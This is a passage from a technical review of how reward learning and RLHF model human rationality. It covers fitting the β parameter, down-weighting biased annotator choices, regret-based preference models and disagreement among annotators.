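Choosing between two routes is usually easier than steering along the best one, so a person's β may depend on what the observer asks them to do. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) studied comparisons, demonstrations and emergency stops, where a person decides when to halt a robot. In their gridworlds, a simulated person gave five pieces of feedback for each of four rewards that the observer knew. The observer chose the β that made this feedback most likely, then used that β to infer an unknown reward from five more pieces of feedback.

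When the simulated people were very noisy, the results with the fitted β were much better than with the common default of β = 1 and about as good as with the true β. Assuming too much rationality did far more damage than assuming too little. To see why, suppose the observer thinks it equally likely that A is better than B by 2 or worse by 2, and the person values A more but picks B by mistake. An observer who assumes β = 0.5 then considers the wrong reward 2.7 times as likely as the right one, while an observer who assumes β = 5 considers it 22,000 times as likely.

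The earlier proof that a wrong β only rescales the reward doesn't apply to this observer, which has little data and must choose among 1,000 fixed candidate rewards. Ghosal and colleagues also try to prove that a low guess for β is safe. They argue that if a person never errs, the true reward should remain a best fit whatever β the observer assumes. But their proof leaves out the denominator of the softmax, which also depends on the reward. After a single choice of A over B, a candidate reward with a larger gap between A and B than the true one always fits better. The case for a low guess therefore rests on the experiments and on a lower β making the observer less confident.

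Fitting β also improved the inferred reward when the simulated people were short-sighted or focused on the most intense moment of an experience, but not when they were too optimistic. Even where it helped, an observer that knew the exact systematic bias often did much better.

In a test with seven people, slippery controls made demonstrations difficult. Fitting the rationality parameter β improved the rewards inferred from demonstrations and did not worsen those inferred from comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. Fitting β helped most when the observer could choose which kind of feedback to request. The sample is tiny, and fitting β required telling people which reward to pursue. Fitting it for language-model annotators would similarly require a set of questions with known answers.

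### Lowering β for biased judgements

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, vary β from one comparison to the next. A language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that an annotator's choice reflects a cognitive bias. For that comparison, β is then

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

which falls from near 1 towards 0 as D rises past a threshold θ. The constant k sets how sharply it falls.

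Suppose three annotators choose a biased answer and one chooses the correct answer. With β = 1 for everyone, the fitted reward model scores the biased answer 1.10 higher. If the judge's estimates lead to β = 0.1 for the three biased choices and 0.9 for the correct one, the best fit scores the correct answer about 1.7 higher.

The experiments used two collections of multiple-choice questions, BRU and the larger CogBias. BRU covers eight biases, including anchoring, the gambler's fallacy and the sunk cost fallacy, and the experiments used 29 biases from CogBias. Simulated annotators favoured the biased answer three times out of four. On CogBias, the language model Mistral-7B chose the correct answer 42.4% of the time before training on their preferences. Training with β fixed at 1 lowered that to 1.8%, while a varying β raised it to 67.6%. Qwen3-8B also improved with a varying β, from 45.8%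 to 60.0%. On BRU, accuracy was 49.2% with a varying β and about 10% with a fixed β, though the test had only 21 questions.

The gain depended on how reliably the judge recognised each bias. Accuracy was over 80 points higher than with a fixed β for the 21 biases that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but at most one point higher for the four that it recognised less than 55% of the time.

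No positive β can describe annotators who choose the worse answer three times out of four. Here β is a weight that lets the judge overrule the majority. That is reasonable for questions with a correct answer, but many choices in RLHF are matters of taste, where calling a preference a bias is a judgement about what people ought to want. Horter and colleagues acknowledge this risk of paternalism.

### Asking about what people overlooked

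People can also leave part of a reward undetermined because they attend to only some features of a task. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) addresses this problem in robotics. Suppose someone shows a robot arm how to carry coffee and keeps the cup away from a laptop, but pays little attention to how close it gets to people. A standard observer would treat the careless movements as evidence that distance from people doesn't matter much.

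The method sorts the features into three groups. It keeps what it inferred about features the person handled carefully, such as distance from the laptop. It discards its estimates for neglected features, and assumes that irrelevant ones, such as distance from an apple on the table, have almost no effect on the reward. The robot then asks the person to compare pairs of movements, choosing pairs that reduce its remaining uncertainty as much as possible. Most of these pairs differ in the neglected features.

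In simulations, this method gave 13% better results than standard active learning after five comparisons, on average across 20 set-ups. In a study with 12 people, the method also improved the inferred reward, and so did telling people which feature the robot was unsure about. The method received the correct groups in this study, so the study didn't test whether the robot could find the neglected features itself.

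Directing people's attention to a neglected feature can also make results worse. Merker and colleagues model a person who follows the instruction as having a β of zero for every other feature, so the person's answers contain no information about how to trade the neglected feature off against the rest. In simulations with one neglected feature, the results improved at first and then got worse as the robot asked more questions.

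### Comparing decisions instead of rewards

When an option consists of several steps, the standard formula assumes that people compare each option's total reward. Knox and colleagues propose that people instead compare each option's total regret, where the regret of a step is the value of the best action minus the value of the action taken.

Suppose every move has a reward of −1 and an annotator watches two clips of two moves each. In one clip the agent heads straight for its goal, and in the other it moves away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the standard model predicts an even split. But moving away leaves the agent four moves farther from the goal than heading straight for it, so the regret model with β = 1 predicts that 98% of people will prefer the first clip.

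Knox and colleagues tested the regret and total-reward models on 1,812 comparisons by 50 people, who had first learned the rules and rewards of a delivery game. The log loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for total reward, compared with 0.69 for guessing. The regret model therefore typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of 57%, and the total-reward model 54%.

The difference in prediction is small, but it also affected the inferred reward. With few comparisons, the regret model led to a near-optimal policy more often. With many comparisons, both models always did, although the regret model usually did slightly better. The conditions favoured the total-reward model, since the researchers had collected extra comparisons specifically to help it. However, the study used only one game, and its players knew the rewards.

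Comparisons based on total reward also determine less about the reward function than comparisons based on regret. Changing the reward for every move from −1 to +1 doesn't affect any comparison of total reward between clips of equal length, but an agent that gets +1 per move would avoid the goal to keep moving. Knox and colleagues prove that regret comparisons always identify the optimal policies.

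*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people compare regret but the observer assumes they compare total reward. The observer then mistakes each action's advantage, the negative of its regret, for its reward. Apart from an added constant, the inferred reward is the true reward after potential shaping by the optimal values, so it ranks policies correctly in the original environment but may not in a new one.

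The two models make the same prediction when people compare two single answers to a prompt. Both answers start from the same prompt and end the task, so the value of the best possible answer cancels and only the difference in reward remains. The choice between the models matters when people compare long conversations or the work of an agent that takes many steps.

People may not have one fixed way of comparing such options, since whether they compare regret or total reward depends partly on how the researcher asks. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, moved people's choices towards either model by showing them the relevant totals or training them to use that model. Changing only the wording of the question also had an effect, but it was significant only in some settings. The training didn't carry over to a new task.

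### Annotators who disagree

Most reward models pool comparisons from many people. If 75% prefer A to B, the pooled data can't show whether each person would choose A 75% of the time or three-quarters of them would always choose it. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) derives the Bradley-Terry formula from the second case, in which each annotator always chooses the answer they value more and the randomness comes from drawing annotators with different biases. A reward model trained on pooled comparisons treats differences in taste as noise around a shared reward.

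Asking each person the same question twice would distinguish the two cases. People with fixed tastes would always repeat their answer, while people who each choose A 75% of the time would repeat it only 62.5% of the time.

Pooling can also break the 90% rule. If three-quarters of annotators always rank the answers A, B, C and the rest always rank them C, B, A, then 75% prefer A to B, B to C, and A to C. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best-fitting rewards mispredict all three figures, as 68%, 68% and 82%. Bakshi and colleagues say differences between voters might also explain their results for related models, since Arena data can't separate such differences from shared errors within a single vote.

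The pooled reward doesn't reflect how strongly each person prefers an answer. Suppose 60% of people slightly prefer answer A, while 40% find A offensive and strongly prefer answer B. If everyone always picks the answer they prefer, the reward model learns a reward for A that is 0.41 higher than for B, however strongly the minority objects.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices can't identify a mixture of annotators with different preferences, and that rankings of at least three answers are necessary. Collecting more anonymous comparisons therefore doesn't help. For example, if half the annotators rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits evenly, just as it would if everyone were indifferent. Full rankings would distinguish the two cases, because indifferent annotators would produce all six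 orders and these annotators would produce only two.

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) uses a set of reward features to model each person's preferences separately, instead of fitting one reward to the whole population. Differences in taste are therefore not treated as noise, but a developer who trains one language model for everyone must still decide how to weigh people's rewards. Comparisons alone can't determine those weights, because each person's inferred reward is scaled by their own β.
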